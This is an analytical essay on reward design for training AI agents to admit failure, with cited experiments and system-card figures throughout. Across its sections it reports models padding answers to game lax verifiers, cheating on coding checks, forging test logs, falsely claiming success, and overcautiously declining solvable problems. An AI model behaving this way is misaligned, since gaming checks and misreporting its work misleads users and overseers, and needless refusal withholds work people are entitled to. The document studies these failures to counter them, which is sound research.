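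Some evidence suggests that the quality of the check matters this much. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to give decisions with reasons, and scored every attempt with an exact verifier, whichever reward the model was training on. The model improved from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on new cases when trained on the exact reward. It learned to pad its answers when trained with a verifier that was lax about whether the reasons were sufficient. Its score from the lax verifier reached 0.940, while its score from the exact verifier fell to 0.667.

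The same experiment counts against grading the outcome alone. A reward that checked only the final decision gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps, because the model soon got the decision right every time, long before its reasons were right. The model's true score drifted down to 0.714. The reward that worked checked the reasons as well as the decision.

Better checks will also be hardest to build for the work that Greenblatt describes, where experts may disagree about whether the result is good. He expects similar behaviour to persist on such tasks, although he thinks there is about a 70% chance that the specific problems he saw will be greatly reduced within a year. Even a perfect check would lower the reward for a false claim only to zero, which is what an admission of failure already earns.

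## The case for penalising a false claim more than an admitted failure

Deducting points for a false claim puts its reward below zero, and therefore below the reward for admitting failure. The size of the deduction needed depends on how often the grader catches false claims.

Suppose an agent knows that it has failed. If it admits the failure, it earns *H*. If it claims success, it earns *S* when the grader misses the false claim and loses *L* when the grader catches it. The agent does better by admitting the failure when

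H > (1 − d)S − dL

which rearranges to

L > ((1 − d)S − H) / d

With *S* = 1 and *H* = 0, the penalty must exceed these values:

| Detection rate *d* | *L* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 |

The required penalty rises steeply as the grader catches fewer false claims, because the penalties for those it catches must cancel out the gains from those it misses. A higher *H* lowers the required penalty, but it may also make agents give up sooner.

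### When the agent is unsure

Often an agent doesn't know whether it has succeeded. Let *c* be the probability that it has, and suppose the check is perfect. A claim of success then earns *cS* − (1 − *c*)*L* on average. If declining to claim success always earns *H*, the agent should claim success only when

c > (H + L) / (S + L)

With *S* = 1 and *H* = 0, this threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*). To gain from claiming success, the agent must therefore be more than 50% confident when the penalty is 1, more than 75% when it is 3 and more than 90% when it is 9. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so the agent gains from claiming success even when success is very unlikely.

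The confidence threshold for claiming success falls when the grader misses some false claims. If the grader catches a share *d* of false claims and never rejects a true one, the threshold becomes 1 − 1/(*d*(1 + *L*)). A penalty of 3 requires 75% confidence when the grader catches every false claim, but only 50% when it catches half. When it catches a quarter, even an agent that is certain it failed can expect to score no worse by claiming success than by admitting failure. To require 75% confidence with a grader that catches half of false claims, a developer needs a penalty of 7.

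*Honesty Is a Race* identifies the confidence threshold as the rule that Chow set out in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, long before language models. A machine that reads printed characters can reject an unclear one and leave it to a person. Chow's rule is to reject when the probability of being right falls below a threshold, which depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to tests of language models. It shows that if a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" is never the best response, however unlikely a guess is to be correct. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines score answers this way, including SWE-bench, which accepts a software patch if it passes unit tests.

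"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding an instruction to each question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The paper gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some national exams, such as India's JEE, have used similar penalties and told candidates about them.

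The prompt should state the threshold because the right level of caution depends on it. Otherwise, a cautious model would do well under a high penalty and badly under a low one, so the ranking of models would depend on a number that wasn't in the prompt. When the threshold is stated, the same model can adjust its caution to each one. Kalai and colleagues also want the instruction in established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, because most leaderboards would still reward guessing if the only change were a few separate honesty tests.

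Their scheme needs some adjustment for agents. A model that answers "I don't know" to a factual question provides nothing to grade, whereas a coding agent can submit a patch and say that it doubts the patch works. If the patch turns out to be correct, a score of 0 gives no credit for useful work.

### Lessons from law enforcement

Economists have studied the trade-off between *L* and *d* in the context of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Gary Becker argued that deterrence depends on both the chance of punishment and its severity, so a state can partly make up for catching fewer offenders with heavier punishments. The required penalties in the table above follow the same logic.

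George Stigler pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that if a minor offence carries as severe a punishment as a serious one, someone who has committed the minor offence has no reason to stop short of the serious one. Economists call the incentive to stop at the lesser offence marginal deterrence. For an agent, the minor offence might be writing "all tests pass" after running only half of them, and the serious one forging a test log to support the claim.

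A larger *L* even makes the forged log more attractive. A false claim earns *S* − *d*(*S* + *L*) on average, so lowering the detection rate by 0.1 raises the agent's average reward by 0.1(*S* + *L*). With *S* = 1, that gain is 0.2 when *L* is 1 and 1 when *L* is 9. A developer can reduce this problem by reserving the largest deductions for fabricated evidence.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, extend the economic model to offenders who report themselves, as companies often do under environmental rules. They identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authorities save the cost of detecting people who come forward, and those people face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

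Graders could make the same saving by spending less effort on admitted failures and more on claims of success. The certainty matters less for a model trained to maximise its average reward. Self-reporters in the legal model still face a penalty, and an agent's admission could also carry a deduction. At *d* = 0.5 and *L* = 3, a false claim earns −1 on average, so an admission that earns −0.5 is still the better choice.

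The analogy with law is limited because these theories describe people who know the penalty and consider it when deciding how to act. A model in training may have no information about *L*. The effect of a penalty also depends on which attempts are grouped together and how the algorithm compares them.

### The penalty in group-relative training

The table uses the same group of eight attempts as before, with two successes, three false claims and three admissions, and assumes a perfect check. It shows each reward and its distance from the group's average, before any division by the standard deviation.

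| Attempt | Pass/fail reward | Distance from average | Reward with *L* = 1 | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.125 |
| False claim | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.875 |
| Admission | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.125 |

With the penalty, training discourages false claims much more strongly and slightly encourages admissions.

How much training encourages an admission depends on the mix of attempts. With five successes, two false claims and one admission, the average reward is 0.375. The admission is 0.375 below that average and each false claim is 1.375 below it. On a task the agent can usually do, training therefore favours success over admission, and admission over a false claim.

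Now suppose that all eight attempts fail, six with a false claim and two with an admission. With *L* = 1, the admissions score 0.75 above the average and the false claims 0.25 below it. But if all eight end in a false claim, each scores −1, which is also the average, so the model learns nothing. A penalty can therefore only work on a model that sometimes admits failure. If a model never does, developers would first have to elicit some admissions, for instance by instructing it to report problems.

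Standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the penalty makes no difference in a group with only two different rewards, such as six false claims and two admissions. It matters only in groups that contain all three outcomes: success, admitted failure and false claim. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

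This explains why an earlier attempt to train a model on stated confidence targets failed. The method put the target in the prompt and set the penalty to match, as Kalai and colleagues suggest. When He and colleagues reproduced it, the model declined to answer about equally often whether the target was 10%, 50% or 90%.

They then removed the division by the standard deviation and trained a four-billion-parameter model on maths and general-knowledge questions. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, although it still fell short of the 90% target.

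Without the division, large penalties can dominate training and make it unstable. To prevent this, He and colleagues shrink all the rewards for a demanding target by the same factor. At a target of 90%, a correct answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9, instead of 1 and 9. The threshold stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of reward to penalty. They phase in the smaller rewards gradually because using them from the start made it harder for the model to learn when to decline.

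The division also limits how far a severe penalty can make up for weak detection. Suppose all eight attempts fail, with four false claims and four admissions, and *d* = 0.1. The grader catches none of the false claims in 66% of such groups, so each false claim has an advantage of +1 and each admission −1. If the grader catches one false claim, that claim's advantage can't fall below about −2.65, however large the penalty. At *L* = 9, where the two reports have equal expected reward under the inequality, false claims still have an average advantage of about +0.56. No penalty can bring that average below +0.5. With this mix of reports, the grader must catch about a quarter of false claims before any penalty can stop their average advantage from being positive.

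Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that extreme penalties have this bounded effect, and give an example from their work on models that cheat in coding tasks. In a group of four cheating attempts and four ordinary failures, training still pushes very slightly towards cheating when the penalty is very large but only 28% of apparent passes are checked. A smaller penalty pushes strongly against cheating when every apparent pass is checked.

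### Evidence from factual questions

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tested a penalty on questions of fact. They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with GRPO on a benchmark called CRAG. A correct answer earned +1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −1. For comparison, they trained the same models on a two-valued reward that gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". These are the results for Llama on CRAG when it could consult retrieved documents:

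| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the two-valued reward, the three-valued reward halved the share of wrong answers and lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 percentage points. On average across four benchmarks, three of which the model had not trained on, the drop in correct answers was larger, from 52.2% to 44.4%, while wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward answered "I don't know" 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the two-valued reward was wrong nearly every time.

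The training records also show that "I don't know" became more common in groups whose other answers were all wrong and less common in groups with at least one correct answer, which matches the arithmetic of the eight attempts.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for "I don't know", which amounts to varying *L*. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, has no effect on GRPO with division by the standard deviation, so each of their schemes is equivalent to one where a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L*.

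| Reward for "I don't know" | Equivalent *L* | Confidence threshold | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 3 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As the threshold rises, the model gives fewer wrong answers and fewer correct ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for "I don't know" is best, but their measure, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, is the same as the average reward in that scheme. If "I don't know" counted for half a point, the +0.5 scheme would score higher, at 51.6 against 49.2, so the best penalty depends on how much the user values an admission.

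A penalty can also be too large for the model. In a test on school maths problems, *Honesty Is a Race* started with a model that was right 70% of the time when it answered. If that model couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong, it should stop answering once the penalty exceeded 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. But it kept answering most problems at a penalty of about 3. At about 9, both training runs ended with the model responding "I don't know" to at least 80% of the problems, most of which it could have solved.

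The same paper found a related effect when models judged whether programs were correct. Models received a reward for any "correct" verdict, whether or not it was right, but for a "buggy" verdict only if they supplied an input that exposed the bug. When the average reward for trying to expose a bug was three times the reward for saying "correct", the two models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before training. An agent under a heavy misreporting penalty might similarly start to deny its real successes.

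It is uncertain how well the results on factual questions carry over to agents. A model answering from memory has to judge what it knows, but an agent can often check the database or run the tests before it reports, which should make accurate reporting easier. However, an agent's report may contain dozens of claims about a long piece of work, and a single reward for the whole attempt does not show which claims are false.

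### Evidence from tasks with actions

No published study appears to have varied *L* for false reports on agent tasks with state checks. Two studies come close. Li and colleagues varied the penalty and the rate of checking, but the penalty was for cheating on a test. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a safe way to stop, but the model made no report on its work.

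In Li and colleagues' main experiment, a model solved programming problems and could pass a weaker check by supplying its own test function. A stronger check with the real tests exposed this cheating but took too many resources to run on every attempt. At the start, the model cheated on 24% of attempts. Li and colleagues ran the stronger check on about a third of the attempts that passed the weaker one. When it detected cheating, they gave the attempt either the ordinary reward for failure (*L* = 0) or a reward as far below that as the reward for success was above it (*L* = *S*).

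With *S* = 1 and a third of cheats caught, the inequality requires *L* to be above 2, so *L* = 1 should be too small. Li and colleagues found this when they checked randomly chosen attempts. Late in training, between 46% and 56% of attempts involved cheating.

They then kept the same moderate penalty but checked the groups with the fewest passing attempts first. An undetected cheat gains most in these groups because it is further above the group's average. Cheating fell almost to zero with only about half as many checks. With *L* = 0, prioritising these groups was no better than choosing groups at random.

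In a second task, an arithmetic puzzle, Li and colleagues combined random checks with a larger penalty. They checked 28% of passing attempts and set the penalty at about 6 on the scale where *S* = 1, well above the 2.6 that the inequality requires. Cheating fell here too, although in their example of four cheats and four failures this penalty removes nearly all of the push towards cheating without reversing it. However, the model's accuracy on new puzzles ended 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with the targeted checks. The researchers attribute such losses to the randomness of the updates, since checking every passing attempt did not cause them.

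Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, a game in which the player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines. The model earned 1 for clearing the board, 0 for hitting a mine, and an amount between the two for avoiding mines without clearing the board. A program determined the result from the board. A middle reward of 0.5 is equivalent to *L* = 1.

With an ordinary training method, the model learned to play safe every time and never cleared a board. Arora and colleagues explain that when nearly every attempt ends the same way, training has too few alternatives to learn from. Their own method optimises a different objective that keeps pushing the model to succeed. The model trained this way cleared 77.4% of boards and hit a mine on 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model trained without a reward for playing safe. The same penalty can therefore produce a better agent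 or a useless one, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers did not test coding agents or other long tasks because of the computing power required.

### Sincere mistakes

The main objection to a misreporting penalty is that it also punishes honest errors. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) describes a task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records and marks each order complete. In one example, the agent records all six orders using real evidence but gets two quantities wrong and leaves the evidence off one entry. In another, it processes only three orders. It marks all six complete in both cases. Both reports are false and both attempts fail a state check, so a fixed penalty *L* reduces the reward for each by the same amount.

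A defender of the fixed penalty can reply that the user is misled either way, and that the penalty gives the agent a reason to check its work. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that it succeeded. With *L* = 1, it earns 0.4 on average if it claims success without checking, and 0.7 if it checks reliably and admits any failure it finds. Under a pass/fail reward it would earn 0.7 in both cases, so checking would raise its reward only if it could also fix the failures it found.

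That reply fails when the agent can't check the result, as when a booking tool confirms a booking that it never saved. A moderate penalty does limited damage in such cases. If the tool works 99% of the time, claiming success is still the better choice for any *L* below 99. But some training attempts will lose points for a reasonable report, which adds noise and may teach the agent to hedge.

RLCR, a method that He et al. and Arora et al. both use for comparison, scales the penalty for a wrong answer to the model's stated confidence, *q*, which is between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one loses *q*², so a wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. The model's average reward is highest when *q* equals its true chance of being right.

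This penalises a cautious mistake only lightly, but it still depends on the grader catching false claims. If the grader catches a share *d* of them, an agent that knows it failed earns the most by stating a confidence of 1 − *d*, which is 50% when the grader catches half. A stated confidence may also be of little use to a customer, who needs to know whether the refund went through.

**Scaling the penalty to harm.** If a false assurance harms the user nine times as much as a true one helps, setting *L* = 9 makes the agent hold back a claim of success until it is 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. It is more feasible for an agent with a narrow job. An airline could decide that a false report of a refund is worse than a false report of a seat change,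 and put the required confidence for each in the agent's instructions. This would still penalise sincere mistakes, with the largest penalties for the most harmful ones.

A grader could deduct points for a false claim only when the agent's own record contradicts its report, since that is evidence the agent knew. This would penalise an agent that skipped three orders and reported success, but spare one whose booking tool gave it wrong information. The grader has to tell such cases apart, and *Hacking or Just Failing?* reports that a more capable LLM monitor does this better.

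Under this approach, an agent can avoid the penalty by not looking for evidence that its claim is false. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which justified its claims of success in its reasoning without verifying them, had the highest rate of false success in Advani's τ²-bench data, at 79%. A penalty that applied only when the agent knew its claim was false would miss many of those reports.

Evidence from inside the model might help a grader detect false claims. *Honesty Is a Race* fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and then trained models on logic problems until they claimed that underivable statements were derivable. After training, the probe still gave different scores to derivable and underivable statements, so the models had kept a distinction that their answers no longer showed. But the scores had shifted so much that, with its original cutoff, the probe classed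 between 55% and 98% of the underivable statements as derivable. A grader that relied on it would have missed most of the false claims.

A two-level penalty would avoid the worst of these problems. A small deduction for every false claim would give agents a reason to check their work, and a larger one for claims the record contradicts would distinguish the skipped orders from the wrong quantities. Having two levels would also preserve the marginal deterrence that Stigler described, since an agent that had made a careless claim could still lose more reward by forging evidence for it.

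## Paying for admitted failure without teaching agents to give up

A developer can make admitting failure more rewarding than falsely claiming success by raising the penalty *L* for a false claim or the credit *H* for an admission. Suppose a success gets a reward of *S* = 1 and the grader catches half of all false claims. By the inequality in the last section, a penalty just above 1 is enough if admissions get no credit, and a credit just above 0.5 is enough if there is no penalty.

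### What each option does to effort

Suppose that working on a task costs the agent *e* in reward, for instance because the developer deducts a little for every step, as Barnes does in OpenSec. An agent that gives up at once and admits it earns *H*. An agent that tries has a probability *p* of succeeding and earning *S*, and if it fails it can still admit that and earn *H*. Trying is therefore worth *pS* + (1 − *p*)*H* − *e* on average, which is more than *H* when

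p(S − H) > e

The penalty *L* does not appear, because an agent that knows it failed and says so never pays it. *H* does appear, because an agent can collect the credit without doing any work. With *S* = 1, a 0.3 chance of success and a cost of 0.1:

| *H* | *p*(*S* − *H*) | Cost of trying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Try |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Try |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.10 | Give up |

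The agent stops trying once *H*, the reward for admitting failure, passes about 0.67. Without a penalty for false claims, admitting failure scores higher than a false claim only if *H* exceeds 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of false claims the grader catches. If the grader catches fewer than a third of them, no value of *H* makes this agent both try and report honestly, so the developer has to add a penalty or deduct less for effort.

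In group-relative training, crediting admitted failure and penalising false claims differ only if the reward also deducts for effort. Shifting or rescaling every reward has no effect in standard GRPO, so a credit of 0.5 with no penalty is equivalent to a penalty of 1 with no credit, except that a deduction of 0.1 for effort weighs twice as heavily in the first scheme.

The calculation changes if an agent that tries and fails gets nothing. This happens when the developer gives credit only for stopping before the attempt, or when the agent can't tell that it failed and so doesn't admit it. Ignoring the effort involved, the agent then tries only when *pS* > *H*. At a 0.3 chance of success, a credit of 0.5 is high enough to stop it from trying. Developers can avoid the first case by giving the same credit for admitting failure after an attempt as for stopping before one.

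### OpenAI's impossible tasks

If a task can't be done, *p* is zero and there is no useful effort to discourage. An admission is the best possible result, and the developer can reward it in full. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training on this principle. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. It used three kinds of task, chosen because earlier models had misreported them often:

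- coding tasks with an obstacle the agent could not remove, such as missing network access or a job too large to finish
- questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors
- requests with an important input missing, such as a question about an image that was not there

OpenAI then compared the model, GPT-5-thinking, with its predecessor, o3. The first three rows show the share of responses that a grader classified as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

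| Evaluation | o3 | GPT-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deception on coding tasks | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Deception with broken browsing tools | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Deception about missing images | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| AbstentionBench recall (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The improvement on coding held for 10 of the 11 types of obstacle. The gain was smallest on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that are unanswerable or badly posed. The other three evaluations closely resemble the training tasks, so they are weaker evidence that the model learned a general habit. The card also doesn't compare GPT-5-thinking with a copy trained without the infeasible tasks, and the two models it does compare differ in many other ways.

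None of the four measures would reveal a model that gives up too easily. Recall on AbstentionBench is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, so a model that abstained on everything would score 1. A test of factual recall in the same card is more informative. Without web access, GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, so it declined about half. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer model made far fewer errors, and its share of correct answers was only two points lower, although OpenAI does not attribute this to the infeasible tasks.

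### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, repeated several of these evaluations on two newer models.

| Deception rate | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Missing images, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing images, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
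| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise in the missing-image results to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which don't let the model say that the image is missing. Guo and colleagues found the same problem with multiple-choice tasks. But GPT-5.2 also did worse with a lenient format. The 54% is not strictly comparable with GPT-5's 9%, because the newer card counts any attempt at an answer.

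The rise on coding tasks has a different explanation. Some tasks did not match the code the agent was working in, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the entire missing codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this "arguably benign" because the model was making a good-faith attempt. If so, the measure counted some persistence as deception, and a reward based on it would have pushed the model towards giving up.

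Deception in real traffic fell over the same period. A low rate in traffic is weak evidence of how a model handles an impossible task, because few users ask about an image they forgot to attach, and the rate also covers other behaviour, including invented citations and claims to be working in the background.

The deception results in the next two cards come from ordinary traffic, so they do not extend the infeasible-task series. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), researchers took users' conversations with GPT-5.2, had the new model write the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses the same method and reports some rates higher than GPT-5.4's and some lower. On coding work by OpenAI's own staff, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, though nearly always at low severity. One behaviour that became more common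 was treating existing work as its own.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a news article on the model's system card, about 0.25% of tasks drawn from OpenAI employees led to behaviour a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results. OpenAI attributes this partly to "overeagerness to complete the task". It is unclear whether the infeasible-task training continued, but these models do not seem to have learned to give up, and one GPT-5.6 model had the highest share of misleading incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench.

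### Too few admissions, or nothing else

Like a penalty, a credit for admitting failure can only work on behaviour the model sometimes shows. Search-R1, an agent that answers questions with a search engine, was trained with a reward that never gave credit for answering "unknown". *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports that Search-R1 abstained in under 1% of cases when given unanswerable questions and a search tool that refused to return results. The average abstention rate of three other agents rose from 24.4% to 83.7% when the tool refused. The reward may not fully explain Search-R1's low rate, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also abstained in only 3.2% of cases.

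*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a way to supply the missing admissions. When the model gives a wrong answer, the training system copies its reasoning and replaces the final answer with a refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot solve this problem." The refusal gets a reward of 0 and the original wrong answer gets −1, so the model trains on both endings to the same reasoning. Because the refusal comes after an attempt, the method does not directly teach the model to refuse before it has started.

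The opposite problem is a model that only ever admits failure. Arora and colleagues, whose Minesweeper results appear in the last section, studied this in a maze. The agent earned 1 for finding its way to a goal, a smaller reward *c* for walking along an open passage to a safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. The goal was reachable in every maze, so the agent never needed the safe square.

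With *c* = 0.1, the agent stopped using the safe square. With *c* = 0.2, it reached the goal some of the time but soon stopped improving, and at every tested value from 0.3 upwards it went to the safe square every time. This fits the rule *pS* > *H*. A failed attempt received no reward, and early in training the agent's chance of reaching the goal was low, so the safe square gave more reward on average. Once the agent always went there, it was stuck, as in Minesweeper. Arora and colleagues show that the push away from such a habit is proportional to how often the agent does anything else.

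Their remedy is to maximise

(1 − c) log(chance of success) + c log(1 − chance of error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so training cannot settle on always falling back. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%. The success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower than with a pass/fail reward. The model declined at least 73% of the problems, but it would have got nearly all of those wrong.

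### When nobody checks the claim

*Honesty Is a Race* studies this competition between an easy verdict and a difficult attempt in more detail, testing it in three settings. The reward is *b* for a verdict that nobody checks and *r* for an attempt that a program confirms.

| | Logic | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Does a goal follow from given facts and rules? | Is this function correct? | Solve a school maths problem |
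| Unchecked verdict, earns *b* | "Derivable", without a valid proof | "Correct" | "I don't know" |
| Attempt, earns *r* if confirmed | "Underivable", with a list of everything that does follow | "Buggy", with an input that exposes the bug | An answer |
| Where the unchecked verdict is right | Derivable goals | Correct programs | Nowhere |

In code, *b* is the reward for saying that a program has no bugs, which is a false assurance if it has one. In maths, *b* is the reward for admitting ignorance. The same analysis therefore covers both a model that learns to bluff and one that learns to give up.

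The unchecked verdict always earns *b*. If the program confirms a share *p* of the model's attempts, an attempt earns *pr* on average, so attempting is better when *pr* > *b*. One of the code models started with *p* = 0.735, and the researchers set *b* = 0.3, so *r* had to exceed about 0.41. In maths, a correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost *L*. Adding *L* to all three scores gives *b* = *L* and *r* = 1 + *L*, so attempting is better when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), the confidence threshold from the last section.

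This leaves out the correct programs. A model shouldn't call those buggy, so training on them pushes it towards "correct". Because the same weights produce every verdict, that push also affects the verdicts on buggy programs. With this effect included, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs when

p·r/b > 1 + κ

Here *p* gives more weight to the programs on which the model still wavers. The term κ is the pull of the correct programs relative to that of the buggy ones:

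κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b)

*W_o* and *W_t* measure how much the model's verdicts vary on correct and buggy programs respectively. A program adds 1/4 if the model is equally likely to call it correct or buggy, and nothing if the verdict is always the same. Here *c* is the average reward the model loses by calling a correct program buggy, and *s* measures how far an update from a correct program shifts the verdict on a buggy one. κ starts large and shrinks as the model's verdicts on the correct programs become more consistent.

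In code, 1 + κ was about 2.1 at the start, so runs with *pr*/*b* between 1 and 2.1 should get worse before improving, and they did. At a ratio of 1.25, one code model's recognition of buggy programs fell from 66% to zero, then climbed to 39% by the end of training. The other's fell from 65% to 7%, then recovered to 49%. A developer who looked only at the first 30 steps would have concluded that the reward taught bluffing. Across the seven conditions tested, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which the researchers define as honesty of 20% or less.

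To test whether checking matters beyond its effect on the average reward, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both gave the same average reward per attempt at the start, but only the checker gave more as attempts improved. Below a ratio of 1, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine matching runs with a checker, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between.

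The surviving runs explain the paper's title. At a starting ratio of 0.95, bluffing earns more reward at first, and attempts become rarer. But the checker rewards only valid attempts, so the remaining ones get better. In the logic task, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio above 1 before attempts disappeared. At a starting ratio of 0.80, attempts disappeared before the ratio passed 1.

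Setting *r* too high also causes problems. At a ratio of 2, both code models still recognised correct programs about as well as before training, but at 3 they called about half of them buggy, as the last section described. An agent that reviews its own code could learn to find fault with sound work if the credit for proven failures is too large.

In maths, the damage is that the model gives up, as it did in the heavy-penalty runs in the last section. At a penalty of about 2.9, the model kept answering because its accuracy rose past the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile. At about 9.4, it needed 90% but reached only 77% to 80%. By the end of training, it declined even problems it had solved eight times out of eight before training.

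Because of this race, it may help to train first at a ratio well above 1 and cut it once the model's success rate has risen. The researchers tried this on the logic task, training one model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then at 0.95, measured by its original success rate. It stayed at least 89% honest, whereas models trained at 0.95 throughout fell to between 6% and 48% before they recovered. On harder logic problems, three runs that started at a high ratio ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for runs that didn't.

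A generous schedule for rewarding admissions favours attempts at first. A developer would start with little or no reward for "I don't know" and raise it once the model succeeds often enough that trying remains worthwhile. *Honesty Is a Race* did not test this schedule on maths problems. Arora and colleagues tried a related idea in the maze, keeping the reward for the safe square at a fixed multiple of the agent's current success rate. This produced a useful agent, but their own method produced a better one.

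These results come from models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained for at most 200 steps on short, artificial tasks. Each code result rests on a single run, and the researchers deliberately rewarded verdicts without checking them, although they could have. They also left out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, and including it would move the threshold. The numbers are unlikely to carry over to a large coding agent, but the early dip and the ceiling are worth looking for in one, because they follow from using one set of weights to produce all the verdicts.

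### Is the admission true?

An admission of failure can be false, either because the agent succeeded or because it blames an obstacle that doesn't exist. If the grader gives a reward of *H* for any message that admits failure, the strategy that takes the least effort is to send that message every time.

Developers who build an obstacle into a task know what a true admission should contain. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) requires the agent to identify what is blocking the task, or to point out the conflict if the instructions contradict each other. Writing only "I was unable to complete this" doesn't meet the requirement. Some of the tasks are traps, in which the input looks usable and the agent discovers the problem only during the work, so it has to start the task to give the right reason for stopping.

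Ordinary tasks have no planted obstacle to compare with the agent's report. A grader could instead require evidence, such as the tool's error message or a failing test, and check it against the record. This would show that the agent met an obstacle, but not that it looked hard for a way around it.

In group-relative training, other attempts at the same task can help with this. A developer could give *H* only if no attempt in the group succeeded. With a 0.3 chance of success and groups of eight, the other seven attempts all fail only about 8% of the time, so an agent that gives up on a feasible task would rarely receive *H*. An honest failure would usually not receive it either, so the developer would still need to penalise false claims to keep their reward below that of an honest failure. The check also stops working if the model gives up on every attempt, since no attempt then succeeds and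 every admission receives *H*.

### Mixing feasible and infeasible tasks

Training a model only on impossible tasks doesn't teach it which tasks are impossible. *Honesty Is a Race* reports a close parallel in one code model trained only on buggy programs. The early dip disappeared, and the model soon recognised every buggy program. But within 30 steps, the share of correct programs it called correct had fallen from 80% before training to zero.

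The share of impossible tasks also matters. Suppose the developer gives a reward of *H* = 1 for declaring a task impossible only when it was, and the agent has a 0.3 chance of success on the other tasks. If half of the tasks are impossible, an agent that declares every task impossible earns 0.5 on average, while one that always claims success earns 0.15. If a tenth are impossible, they earn 0.1 and 0.27. The two strategies earn the same when about 23% of tasks are impossible. An agent that investigates each task and admits only real obstacles does better than both, but a model that can't yet tell the tasks apart will learn whichever shortcut earns more.

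Mixing can also repair damage from ordinary training. According to *Honesty Is a Race*, Song, Shi and Zhao's *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable maths problems. Adding such problems to the training set, and rewarding refusal only on those, made models refuse them again.

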